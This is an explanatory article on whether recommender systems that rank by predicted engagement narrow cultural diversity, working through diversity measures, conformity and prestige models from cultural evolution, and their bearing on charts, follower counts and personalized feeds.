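# Does optimizing for predicted engagement narrow cultural and informational diversity?

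## What is being optimized, and which kinds of diversity could it narrow?

A recommender system is software that uses data on past behavior to select and order items for a user. Streaming services use these systems to fill their home pages, social networks to order their feeds, and online shops to suggest purchases. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, put the share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations at about 80%. People watched about 97 billion hours on Netflix in the first half of 2026, so even a slight bias in what the software puts first changes what many people watch.

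Critics fear that optimizing for predicted engagement could narrow diversity in two opposite ways. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the fear that personalization confines each person to material that suits their existing tastes. Others fear homogenization, where people with different tastes end up with the same few hits. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) point out that earlier research treated the two as a trade-off, in which reducing one increases the other. Much of the confusion arises because "diversity" refers to several quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

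### From past behavior to a ranked list

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides a typical recommender into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, shallow process then picks candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items. A heavier model scores each candidate for the particular user and context. Finally, the platform reorders the scored list for secondary aims, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

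The score usually rests on predicted engagement, a model's estimate of how likely a person is to click, play, finish, like or return to an item. The social network X released the code for its main feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and it makes a good specimen. In the documentation that X (2026) updated in May, a neural network takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and puts out, for each candidate post, the probabilities of fifteen different actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

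score = Σ weight × P(action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes an earlier formula with the same structure, which the company published when it was still called Twitter.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50 (these numbers are invented). A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more argumentative post, with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report, scores 0.29 and ranks higher. "Engagement" therefore means whatever mix of actions the company has decided to count. The score also has no term for what other people are reading, so it doesn't account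 for how similar different people's feeds are. X does lower the scores of repeated authors, but that step varies the posts within one person's feed.

Collaborative filtering is the classic way to make such predictions, and it is simple enough to do by hand. Google's tutorial *Collaborative filtering* starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a 1 wherever the user watched the film. The model gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It adjusts these numbers until the dot product of a user's list and a film's list (the sum of the products of matching numbers) is near 1 if the user watched the film and near 0 otherwise.

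In this example, the first number runs from children's films (−1) to films for adults (+1), and the second from arthouse (−1) to blockbuster (+1). For a viewer at (0.8, −0.5), an arthouse film for adults at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94. A blockbuster for adults at (0.8, 0.8) scores 0.24, and a children's blockbuster at (−0.8, 0.8) scores −1.04, so the arthouse film ranks first. In practice, the model learns the numbers from the table, so nobody has to define "arthouse". People who watched the same films end up with similar numbers, and when one of them likes a film, the model recommends it to the others.

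The method has much more data on some titles than on others. A hit has millions of 1s in its column and an obscure documentary may have a few dozen, so the estimate for the documentary is noisy. Aridor and colleagues describe a recommender that falls back on the popular title when the signal for a less popular one is weak. This tendency to over-recommend popular items because the system has more data on them is called popularity bias, and it can narrow consumption even if no one intends it to. An algorithm that extracts more from sparse data should therefore have less of this bias.

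### Clicks as a stand-in for satisfaction

A platform wants people to keep coming back for years, but it ranks on clicks and plays largely because those signals arrive immediately. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain from inside Pinterest, the image-sharing service, why return visits are harder to use. They are sparse and delayed, and it is hard to tell which earlier recommendation led to one.

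The Pinterest team studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behavior on a given day that preceded a jump to three or more active days in each of the next two weeks, which about 4% of these users made. When the team compared each day with the user's own history, heavy clicking was associated with a higher chance of this lasting return. When they adjusted for how many images Pinterest had shown the user, dense clicking was associated with a lower chance. Light contact with many categories showed the same reversal. Saving images and exploring several different categories in depth were associated with a higher chance under both methods. These are correlations, and the model behind them predicted only moderately well, but they suggest that a ranker trained on raw clicks may optimize for the wrong behavior. They also suggest that skimming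 ten subjects is different from exploring three in depth, though a simple count of categories would give skimming the higher score.

An alternative is to ask people directly, but *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes survey answers as extremely sparse. It also describes behavior alone as a poor guide to the absolute level of satisfaction, but reports a strong correlation between the answers and what viewers did, so behavior is still a useful proxy. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement improves long-term retention, and that a person who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

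The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that a less varied feed may be more engaging in the short term but spoil the experience in the long term. A company that optimizes for engagement over the next year therefore has a commercial reason to keep some variety in each user's feed, which a company optimizing for the next click lacks. In *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) add that a platform that recommends only its biggest hits won't attract smaller and newer creators. These incentives protect variety only to the extent that losing it would drive away users or creators.

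### Whose variety?

Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Between-user diversity is how much consumption differs from person to person. Aggregate diversity is how evenly total consumption is spread over items or categories. Production diversity is how much the works being made differ from one another, including works that hardly anyone consumes. Most diversity calculations in recommender research cover only the variety of what one user gets, or its average over users, according to *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020).

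Anwar and colleagues define the first pair precisely by placing every item at a point on a genre line. Individual diversity is the variance of the genres a user consumes, averaged over users. Between-user diversity is the variance, across users, of each user's mean genre. They define the filter bubble effect as between-user diversity divided by individual diversity, so it is strong when users' mean genres are far apart and each user consumes a narrow range. Homogenization is strong when both quantities are low. Because between-user diversity compares only means, it can treat someone who watches only items near the middle of the line and someone who alternates between the two extremes as alike.

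Production diversity, the variety in what creators make, is the easiest kind to confuse with something else. Bengani and colleagues use the similar term "producer diversity" for how audiences are spread across creators. Producer diversity can be high while production diversity is low, for example if a thousand bands had equally large audiences but all played the same song.

### Two formulas and what they miss

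The usual measures start from shares. Let pᵢ be the fraction of all plays that goes to item i. Shannon entropy, borrowed from information theory, is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market concentration, is

HHI = Σ pᵢ²

Entropy is 0 when all plays go to one item and rises as plays spread out, while the HHI falls from 1 towards 0. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) describes the same quantity as the HHI in ecology, where it is called Simpson's index, as the chance that two random picks are of the same type.

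Entropy and the HHI both convert into an "effective number" of items, the number of equally popular items that would give the same reading. The conversions are e^H for entropy and 1/HHI for the HHI, and both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains that members of this family differ in how much weight they give to rare or dominant types. If one song has half of all plays and fifty songs have 1% each, entropy gives about 14 effective songs and the HHI gives 3.9. Compared with a market of four equally popular songs, this market is much more diverse by entropy but very slightly less diverse by HHI. The mathematician Tom Leinster, in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), warns against attaching too much importance to a single number.

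Neither formula uses any information about what the items are, which is a worse problem for measuring cultural diversity. Four equally popular songs have an entropy of 1.39 whether they are a raga, a polka, a fugue and a drill track or four near-copies of one hit. Ecologists want a diversity measure to fall when species become more alike, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among the axioms for a good measure. Measures based only on shares cannot meet this requirement. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, separates diversity into the number of types (variety), the evenness of their shares (balance) and how different the types are (disparity). Entropy and HHI reflect variety and balance but not disparity.

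One repair is Rao–Stirling diversity, which weighs each pair of items by how unlike they are:

Δ = Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ) pᵢ pⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j, from 0 to 1, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. For four equally popular songs with nothing in common, Δ is 0.75. If every pair is 90% similar, Δ drops to 0.075, while entropy and HHI do not change. Someone has to define similarity, though, and even a good definition loses information. Take three works with three traits each. If all three share one trait, they have seven distinct traits in total. If each pair shares a different trait, they have six. Every pair is equally similar in both cases, so Δ is the same, as van Dam shows.

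Counting categories instead of titles is an easy and common fix, but it misses differences within a category. Spotify had thirteen podcast categories in 2019, one of which was "News & Politics". If a listener had switched from a left-wing show to a right-wing one in that category, the count would have shown no change.

### Four users

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which each user's consumption becomes more diverse while consumption across the platform becomes less diverse. On a platform with four users and four items, each user at first consumes just one item, a different one for each user. A recommender then moves all four users to the same pair of items, A and B.

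Before the change, each user has one item with a share of 1, so individual entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Afterwards, each user has two items with a share of 0.5 each, so individual entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69. Across the platform, consumption goes from four items with a share of 0.25 each to two items with a share of 0.5 each.

| | Before (A, B, C, D) | After (AB, AB, AB, AB) |
|---|---|---|
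| Individual entropy | 0 | 0.69 |
| Aggregate entropy | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Aggregate HHI | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Effective items per user | 1 | 2 |
| Effective items overall | 4 | 2 |
| Between-user diversity (overall ÷ per user) | 4 | 1 |

The last row uses a rule that van Dam takes from ecology: total diversity equals diversity within groups times diversity between them. In that row, 4 means four entirely different diets and 1 means everyone has the same diet.

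The recommender doubled the range of items the average user played, but half the catalogue lost its whole audience and users all played the same things. The company could truthfully report the first result, and a critic could truthfully report the other two. Plays also rose from four to eight, so the change succeeded by the measure that the ranking maximizes.

Likeness complicates even the cheerful half of this. Suppose A and B are both true-crime podcasts, C is comedy and D is news. Counted by category, individual entropy is 0 before and 0 after, and the widening has vanished, while aggregate entropy falls from 1.04 to 0. Nor does the pattern have to run in this direction. In Holtz and colleagues' own experiment on Spotify, personalization made individual listening narrower and listeners less like one another. (Their abstract calls the second result a rise in "aggregate diversity", but the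 measure tracks differences between listeners, which makes it a between-user figure.)

### Narrower than what?

Real platforms rarely have a clear "before" like the one in the four-user example, and Bengani and colleagues find no consensus on what the baseline should be. Researchers have used at least four baselines, and a result measured against one is weak evidence about results against the others.

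The most natural comparison is with no recommender at all. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but reduced aggregate diversity. In the Spotify experiment, the control group instead got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. Since everyone in the same demographic group gets identical suggestions, almost any personalization will make people differ more.

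Human editors are a third baseline. Bengani and colleagues cite a two-month audit of Apple News in which CNN, Fox News and People supplied over 45% of the "trending stories" chosen by an algorithm, while the Washington Post, CNN and NBC News supplied 24% of the "top stories" chosen by editors. The algorithm's selection was more concentrated, but the gap may partly reflect the different purposes of a trending section and a front page.

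Finally, a recommender can be compared with an older algorithm. Aridor and colleagues compared Netflix's evolving recommender with a version frozen at the start of a 60-day test. This design can show whether the newer software concentrates viewing more than the older software did, but not whether either does so more than a video shop would.

Whether a recommender appears to increase or reduce diversity can depend on the baseline. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of two million Netflix users to compare the current recommender with several baselines. It led to much more diverse consumption than a popularity list or the collaborative filtering Netflix used a decade earlier, but slightly less than random recommendations. These are simulations by researchers with ties to the company, but whatever the exact numbers,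 a claim that recommenders increase or reduce diversity is incomplete without a baseline.

### From consumption to culture

The levels and baselines are enough for assessing what people watch from day to day, but the larger worry is about what a culture keeps and loses. To study that, researchers borrow from evolutionary theory. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine culture*, describe cultural change through three properties. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population, such as songs, recipes, beliefs and ways of raising children. Transmission is the passing of traits from one person to another through observation or teaching. Selection occurs when some traits become more common because people adopt them more often than others. People select traits partly on merit, but they also copy what is common (conformist bias) and people whom others look up to (prestige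 bias).

In this account, recommenders act on transmission and selection by changing which traits people encounter and from whom. They don't add variation themselves, but they later affect it indirectly, as creators anticipate what will get the widest distribution and make more of it. The recommender then learns from how people respond to this new content, creating a feedback loop in which its outputs shape the behavior it later learns from.

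The case against engagement ranking can now be put as a chain:

1. Ranking by predicted engagement narrows what people consume, compared with some realistic alternative.
2. Narrower consumption narrows what people make and what they believe, because creators follow the audience and people mostly adopt ideas they have met.
3. A society with fewer kinds of work and belief in circulation is worse at error correction, the process by which a group detects that a belief, practice or value is mistaken and replaces it.

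Each step can fail separately. Aggregate diversity could fall while musicians with forty listeners keep making unusual records, because recording is cheap and they enjoy it. Production could narrow without affecting anyone's mistakes, as when pop songs get shorter introductions.

The third step also depends on which level of diversity has changed. Suppose the items in the four-user example are answers to a factual question and C is correct. At first, one user in four has the correct answer but nothing to compare it with. After the recommender changes, everyone can compare A with B, but nobody has C. If A were correct instead, the same change would have spread the correct answer from one user to all four.

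## How do conformity and prestige change the variety in a culture?

People copied one another long before software ranked content, and some ways of copying reduce variety on their own. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) laid much of the groundwork for identifying which ones do. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) illustrates the book's main distinctions with table tennis. A player can try several grips and keep the best one (direct bias), copy the grip of whoever scored the most points (indirect bias), or give extra weight to the grip most players use (frequency-dependent bias).

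*The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) connects conformist copying to the striking differences in behavior among genetically similar people in similar environments. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White added a theory of prestige. The most skilled people tend to attract the most followers, so a newcomer who can't judge skill can go by how many followers each person has.

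### Copying the majority more than its share

The definition of conformity in this field is stricter than the everyday one. If 60% of a town eats with chopsticks, a newcomer who copies a random resident has a 60% chance of using chopsticks. That is unbiased copying, even though the newcomer will probably end up with the majority. A conformist newcomer has a chance above 60%. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, express this with a short rule for two competing variants, A and B:

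P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

Here x is the share of people who have A, P(A) is the chance that a learner adopts A, and f is the strength of conformity. With f = 2 and x = 0.6, P(A) is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. In a large population, about 69% of people then have A, and the next round starts from that share.

| Share with A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
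| f = 2 (conformity) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| f = 1.1 (weak conformity) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| f = 1 (unbiased copying) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| f = 0.5 (anti-conformity) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Each round raises the odds of A, x / (1 − x), to the power f. With f = 2, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1, 26 and 657. Any f above 1 therefore takes the leading variant towards 100%, and the size of f affects only the speed. Even with f = 1.1, A passes 99% in round 26. A bias that small would be very hard to notice in one person, because it raises their probability of adopting A in the first round only from 60% to 61%.

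Unbiased copying doesn't change a variant's expected share, though chance still moves the actual share up or down. When f is below 1, learners adopt common variants less often than their share, which is called anti-conformity. Anti-conformity protects variety because it helps a variant most when the variant is close to disappearing. With f = 0.5, a variant that only 1% of people have rises to 9% in one round. Anti-conformity can't bring back a variant that nobody has, since the rule gives zero when x is zero.

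### A plurality is enough

Most cultural choices have more than two options. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, worked out what happens with any number of variants. In their simplest version, each learner looks at three random people, and the share pᵢ of variant i changes in one round by

D pᵢ (pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²)

where D is positive for conformity and negative for anti-conformity. The sum is the HHI, the concentration index from the previous section. Under conformity, then, a variant grows only while its share is larger than the HHI of the whole population.

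Suppose three variants have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The HHI is 0.345, so the top two, whose shares exceed it, both grow at first at the expense of the third. As they grow, the HHI rises until it exceeds the runner-up's share. The runner-up then shrinks until only the leader remains, even though 60% of the population began with another variant. Denton and colleagues find that if two variants tie exactly for the lead, each ends at 50% and the others vanish. Their model has no random fluctuations, however, and in a real population chance would soon break the tie.

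Weak anti-conformity moves all the variants towards equal shares, so each of a thousand variants would end up with 0.1%. Strong anti-conformity can overshoot, so that the shares never settle. In one simulation with three variants, in which each person observed 15 others, one variant stayed at 33% while the other two swapped between 26% and 41% every generation. In another, the shares fluctuated chaotically. Variety survived in both simulations, but a variant's popularity in one generation was a poor guide to its popularity in the next.

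Treating conformity as having a fixed strength is a simplification, because it can vary with how common a choice is. Denton and colleagues cite an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females mate with males painted pink or green. When 60% of the females chose one color, the watchers chose it more than 60% of the time, but when 83% chose it, the watchers chose it less than 83% of the time. People may treat a fashion similarly, adopting it while it is catching on and avoiding it once it is very common. With this mix of conformity and avoidance, a population can settle with one variant more common than the other, without losing the rarer one.

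A lopsided distribution is also weak evidence of conformity. In *Modelling cultural evolution*, Jansson (2026) simulated guests choosing among five restaurants. When each new guest chose in proportion to the number already seated, some restaurants were much busier than others, but the busiest one changed during the evening. When Jansson raised the numbers to a power above 1, as in the conformity rule, one restaurant came to dominate. The two cases can be distinguished only by tracking whether the same restaurant stays busiest over time.

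### Whose majority?

Conformity can eliminate variety within groups while preserving it between them. Suppose two villages are the same size, and 90% of people in the first and 30% in the second have variant A, while everyone else has variant B. If villagers copy only their neighbors, with f = 2, then after three rounds over 99.9% of the first village has A and about 99.9% of the second has B. Each village is now nearly uniform, but each variant is held by about half of the total population.

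If everyone now copies from both villages combined, A starts with a 60% share overall, so the shares follow the first row of the table, and after four rounds almost nobody has B. The villagers are as conformist as before. B disappears only because they now copy from a larger group, in which people with B are a minority.

Local conformity can keep villages different despite a lot of migration. If the villages start at 90% and 10% and exchange a tenth of their people before each round, unbiased copying brings them to about 54% and 46% after ten rounds. With f = 2, they settle near 98% and 2% because the newcomers keep adopting the local custom. Kunst and Mesoudi describe a similar pattern among immigrants, whose values tend to move less towards those of the majority society when more people of their own ethnic background live nearby.

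Conformity can also erase differences between groups. If 60% of people in one village and 90% in another start with A, both villages end up with A. The outcome depends on which majority people see, and a recommender may change that by showing them what is popular across a whole platform.

### Prestige as an urn

Prestige bias means copying people because many others already attend to, defer to or copy them. Success bias means copying people because they visibly do well. Egozi and Ram describe an experiment by Chudek and colleagues that found prestige bias in children aged three and four. The children saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. Their odds of learning from the watched adult were more than twice their odds of learning from the ignored one.

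Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) point out in *Formalising prestige bias* that researchers use "prestige" for two rather different signals. One is something about the person, such as a job title or expensive clothes. The other is how other learners treat the person. A job title doesn't change when more people copy its holder, but each new follower adds to a person's follower count, which makes further followers more likely.

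Egozi and Ram modeled prestige as a count of followers. In each generation, N newcomers replace N older people. The newcomers choose one after another, and each picks one older person and copies that person's trait. The chance of picking person j is proportional to

α × (success of j) + (1 − α) × (number of newcomers who have already picked j)

where α is the weight on success, between 0 and 1. If all newcomers judge success alike and use the same α, the process is what mathematicians call a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of colored balls, then puts it back along with a new ball of the same color. Each older person is a color. Success determines how many balls of that color the urn holds at the start, and every newcomer's choice adds one.

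If two equally successful singers, Ana and Ben, compete for newcomers and half the weight is on success (α = 0.5), each starts with one ball. The first newcomer picks Ana with probability 1/2. Ana then has two of the three balls, so the second newcomer picks her with probability 2/3. If both pick her, the third does too with probability 3/4. The chance that all three pick the same singer is 2 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4) = 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they ignored one another. With 10% of the weight on success, each singer starts with a ninth of a ball, and the second newcomer copies the first one's choice with probability 10/11.

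Before anyone chooses, though, Ana can still expect 1.5 followers, the same as if nobody cared about prestige. Egozi and Ram prove that whenever α is the same for everyone, a person's expected number of followers depends on success alone. Prestige only makes the actual number more variable, so unlike conformity, it doesn't favor common variants. A rare trait gains as much as a common one if the first few newcomers happen to pick someone who has it.

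Egozi and Ram conclude that success bias acts like natural selection, because it steadily makes better variants more common. They conclude that prestige bias acts like random drift, in which the shares of variants change because of chance in whom people copy. Their model resets everyone's following to zero in each generation, so it leaves out fame that lasts for decades.

### A thousand people who drift like fifty

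Drift is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses often stray further from 50% heads than a thousand do. When a few people have most of the followers, a large population drifts like a small one. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, measure this with effective population size, Ne. It is the size of an idealized population, in which everyone is equally likely to serve as a model, that drifts at the same rate as the real one. For a population of constant size N,

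Ne = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each person. If only R people can serve as models in each generation, Ne equals R, however many people copy them. In Egozi and Ram's model, Ne = αN + (1 − α).

The loss of variety follows from a short argument. Let H be the chance that two people picked at random have different variants, which is 1 minus the HHI. In the next round, both copied the same person with probability 1/Ne, in which case they must match. Otherwise they differ with probability H. So H shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/Ne per round, and after t rounds

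H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/Ne)^t

With Ne = 1,000, about 90% of the variety remains after 100 rounds (0.999^100 = 0.905). With Ne = 50, only about 13% does (0.98^100 = 0.133). In a community of 1,000 people, Egozi and Ram's formula gives an Ne of about 50 when learners put 5% of the weight on success and 95% on the number of followers. Rare variants disappear from this community when nobody copies the people who have them, even though nobody has anything against the variants themselves.

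The formula leaves out innovation, which keeps adding variants. Deffner and colleagues compare two populations in which a tenth of learners invent something new. They expect 223 variants at a time in the first, which has always had 500 members. They expect only 41 in the second, which has 1,000 members today but an Ne of about 92 because it shrank to ten people ten generations ago.

Variety also depends on the pattern of contact between people. In Deffner and colleagues' simulations, networks with a few highly connected hubs had an Ne well below the number of people, and less variety. Networks of tight local clusters had an Ne above the number of people, because rare variants could survive within a cluster. Adding links at random made no difference, and even a little migration between two isolated populations gave each of them more variants, so more connections did not reduce variety in general.

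A high effective population size (Ne) doesn't guarantee variety. Strong conformity reduces variety to almost nothing, but once everybody has the same variant, everyone is about equally likely to serve as a model, and Ne rises back to nearly the number of people. Strong anti-conformity makes Ne lower than unbiased copying does, yet more variants survive. Ne measures how much chance matters, while conformity changes the share each variant is expected to have, so a study that tracks only chance or only expected shares can miss a large loss of variety.

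Drift also makes a population less likely to adopt better variants and more likely to adopt worse ones. Suppose one person in 1,000 starts a new practice, and the old practice scores 0.5% lower on success. If learners look only at success, Egozi and Ram's approximation gives the new practice about a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If they put 90% of the weight on prestige, its chance falls to 0.16%, not much better than the 0.1% for a practice with no advantage at all. For a new practice that is worse by the same margin, the same shift toward prestige raises the chance from about one in two million to about one in 1,700. When a new practice does take over, strong prestige bias makes it spread faster, which helps only if the practice is good.

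Prestige can still be a sensible guide for an individual. Egozi and Ram also simulated learners who each chose how much weight to give success and the crowd, so as to minimize their own expected error. Early learners relied on success, and later learners relied more on the crowd. The average error fell to 0.046, compared with more than 0.74 when everyone used the same fixed weight. The later learners could trust the crowd because the people in it had looked at success.

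### Reading the bias from the data

If individuals conform, their chance of adopting a behavior should follow an S-shaped curve as the behavior becomes more common. The chance is lower than the behavior's share of the population when the behavior is rare and higher than that share when it is common. Many studies of people and animals have inferred conformity from such curves.

Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, tested this inference by simulating 100 individuals under ten copying rules. Two rules without conformist bias also produced curves that an S fitted better than a straight line did. Under one of them, everyone copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Five people are more likely to agree by chance than a hundred are, so the variant most of the five used was copied more often than its share of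 the whole population would predict. Under the other, everyone preferred one of the two variants.

Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reran the simulations and traced the second result to how Acerbi's team had pooled the runs. Every run started with equal shares, but the preferred variant was A in some runs and B in others. Pooling them joined two straight lines of different slopes into a roughly S-shaped curve. The reruns confirmed the result with five demonstrators, but only in groups of at most 100 with at most five demonstrators.

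Acerbi and colleagues replied (2018) that real experiments also pool their groups, and that small groups with a few leaders are not unusual. They also argued that the problem could affect a well-known study of great tits that learned to open a puzzle box by sliding a door left or right. They withdrew that argument in a correction (2019) because they had used the total of about 2,200 observations across all the birds instead of the relevant number, about six per bird.

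Smaldino and colleagues showed that the problem is narrower than the 2016 paper suggested, but an S-shaped curve still can't prove conformity, because it doesn't show whom each individual copied. This is a serious gap for the question of variety, because conformity spreads the most common variant, while a population that copies five demonstrators adopts whatever those five come to agree on, even if it is rare among everyone else. Telling the two processes apart requires records of who copied whom.

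Direct evidence of conformity in people is mixed. Acerbi and colleagues accept that some experiments found individuals copying the majority disproportionately, but note that the participants could easily see the popularity of each option on a screen. Play counts give platform users much the same information. In a more everyday setting, *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports no disproportionate copying. Participants could write or draw on cards and slightly preferred writing. According to the study, this preference and proportional copying would raise the share of writing to roughly 80% even if the display began with only drawings, so a population can become more uniform without any conformist bias.

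### Names, dogs and words

Baby names offer some of the best data on copying, because governments record nearly all of them. Models in which parents copy names at random reproduce the overall distribution of name popularity, and similar models do the same for dog breeds and chart songs. But other statistics, such as how names rise and fall, don't fit random copying, according to the review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*.

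Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, instead used year-to-year changes in how common names were. They grouped names by frequency and estimated how fast the names in each group grew. In US records of 245 million people since 1935, names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6% a year. France, Norway and the Netherlands had similar patterns. This is the opposite of conformity and helps rare names survive, but the effect is slow. At 1.4% a year, a name takes about 50 years to double its share.

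In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) found that a bias against new names explained South Australian data better than random copying did, although they didn't fit the model with that bias rigorously. Their result and Newberry and Plotkin's could both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because Newberry and Plotkin left out US names rarer than one in 10,000, and newly invented names start out that rare. Perhaps most new names fail, while uncommon names that are already established do well.

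The same pattern of growth rates can have different causes. Among the 153 breeds in the American Kennel Club's records for 1926 to 2005, the rarest grew by an average of 16% a year and the most common slowly declined. Owners avoiding common breeds could produce this pattern, but Newberry and Plotkin also got it from a simulation in which owners ignored how common a breed was and just preferred newer ones. The simulation also produced booms and busts like those in the real records, which a response to popularity alone can't explain. They therefore call their estimates "effective" frequency dependence, meaning the average advantage or disadvantage at each level of popularity, whatever causes it.

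Popularity affects words differently from first names. Pagel, Beaumont and colleagues (2019), in *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection*, found that a common word gains an extra advantage over rivals with the same meaning, as "sofa" does over "settee". Newberry and Plotkin note that people use millions of first names and hundreds of dog breeds, but virtually one word for baseball. Parents may like a name because it is unusual, but nobody would understand a speaker who used a private word for baseball. Music could be like names in this respect, and political vocabulary like other words, so a finding about one kind of culture is weak evidence about another, even when the same people take part in both.

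## Does ranking by predicted engagement strengthen conformity and prestige?

Conformity and prestige bias describe how people choose among the options they see, and ranking software changes which options those are. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that this software often reflects the strategies people already use to decide whom and what to copy, though the resemblance is closer for some designs than for others.

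### Charts, followers and neighbors

A chart of the most-played songs comes closest to conformity. Acerbi (2016) argues in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* that top lists implement a variant of conformist bias by giving disproportionate publicity to already popular items. A visible play count needn't have this effect, because listeners may choose songs in proportion to the counts. A top-ten list adds a cut-off, so the tenth song appears and the eleventh doesn't, even if they are one play apart.

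Still, a chart differs somewhat from the conformity rule. Suppose listeners choose among three songs purely by position, with 50% playing the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. Songs that start with 36%, 34% and 30% of plays then move to 50%, 30% and 20%, so a two-point lead becomes a 20-point lead. The shares then stay the same in later rounds, whereas conformist copying would continue until the leader had every play. A song that started with 70% would fall to 50%. A sorted list can therefore make a market very unequal and still leave the lower songs an audience, provided some people scroll down.

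Some popularity rankings count activity instead of approval. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) analyzed millions of snapshots of Reddit's r/popular feed over 11 months and found that a post's recent rate of comments influences its rank. Since a comment can be a complaint, a post may rise in the feed without many people liking it.

Follower counts resemble prestige, but Acerbi notes that a large following may make people more willing to copy someone and also means that more people receive each post. Either effect could explain why links from accounts with many followers spread further in a Twitter study he reviews. Recommendations can also influence who gains followers. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions disproportionately benefited the most popular users. In the urn model, prestige gave nobody an advantage on average, but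 that no longer holds if a recommender gives the most popular accounts more than their proportional share of new followers.

Personalized recommendation is more like copying the majority among people similar to oneself. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), the earliest collaborative algorithms imitated the way people ask trusted friends for advice. The software finds the k users whose records are most like the target user's, called neighbors, and scores each item by a weighted sum of their ratings:

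score(u, i) = C Σ w(u, v) × r(v, i)

Here u is the target user, v is each neighbor who rated item i, w is how similar v is to u, r is v's rating, and C is a normalizing term. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) matches different settings of such algorithms to strategies of social learning. It measures a person's influence by how much their ratings contribute to other people's recommendations, so someone can have a lot of influence without any visible prestige.

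Ranking the results can be conformist, even though adding up the neighbors' ratings isn't. If six of a user's ten equally similar neighbors played song A and the other four played song B, copying a random neighbor would lead to A 60% of the time, while the ranked list would put A first every time.

### One platform, two audiences

Personalization can preserve differences between groups while reducing variety within each one. A platform might have 600 metal fans and 400 folk fans, with each group splitting its plays 50%, 30% and 20% among three bands of its own. In the extreme case where everyone plays only the top-ranked band, a single chart for the whole platform would leave everyone hearing the leading metal band. With personalized lists, metal fans would hear only that band, and folk fans would hear only the leading folk band.

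| Effective number of bands (1/HHI) | At the start | One chart for all | Personalized lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each audience | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Across the platform | 5.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Between audiences (platform ÷ within) | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

Each group keeps its own favorite, as in the two villages where people copied only their neighbors, but four of the six bands still lose all their listeners. The smaller group loses this protection if the software picks neighbors too widely, because the larger audience's choices then outweigh the smaller one's.

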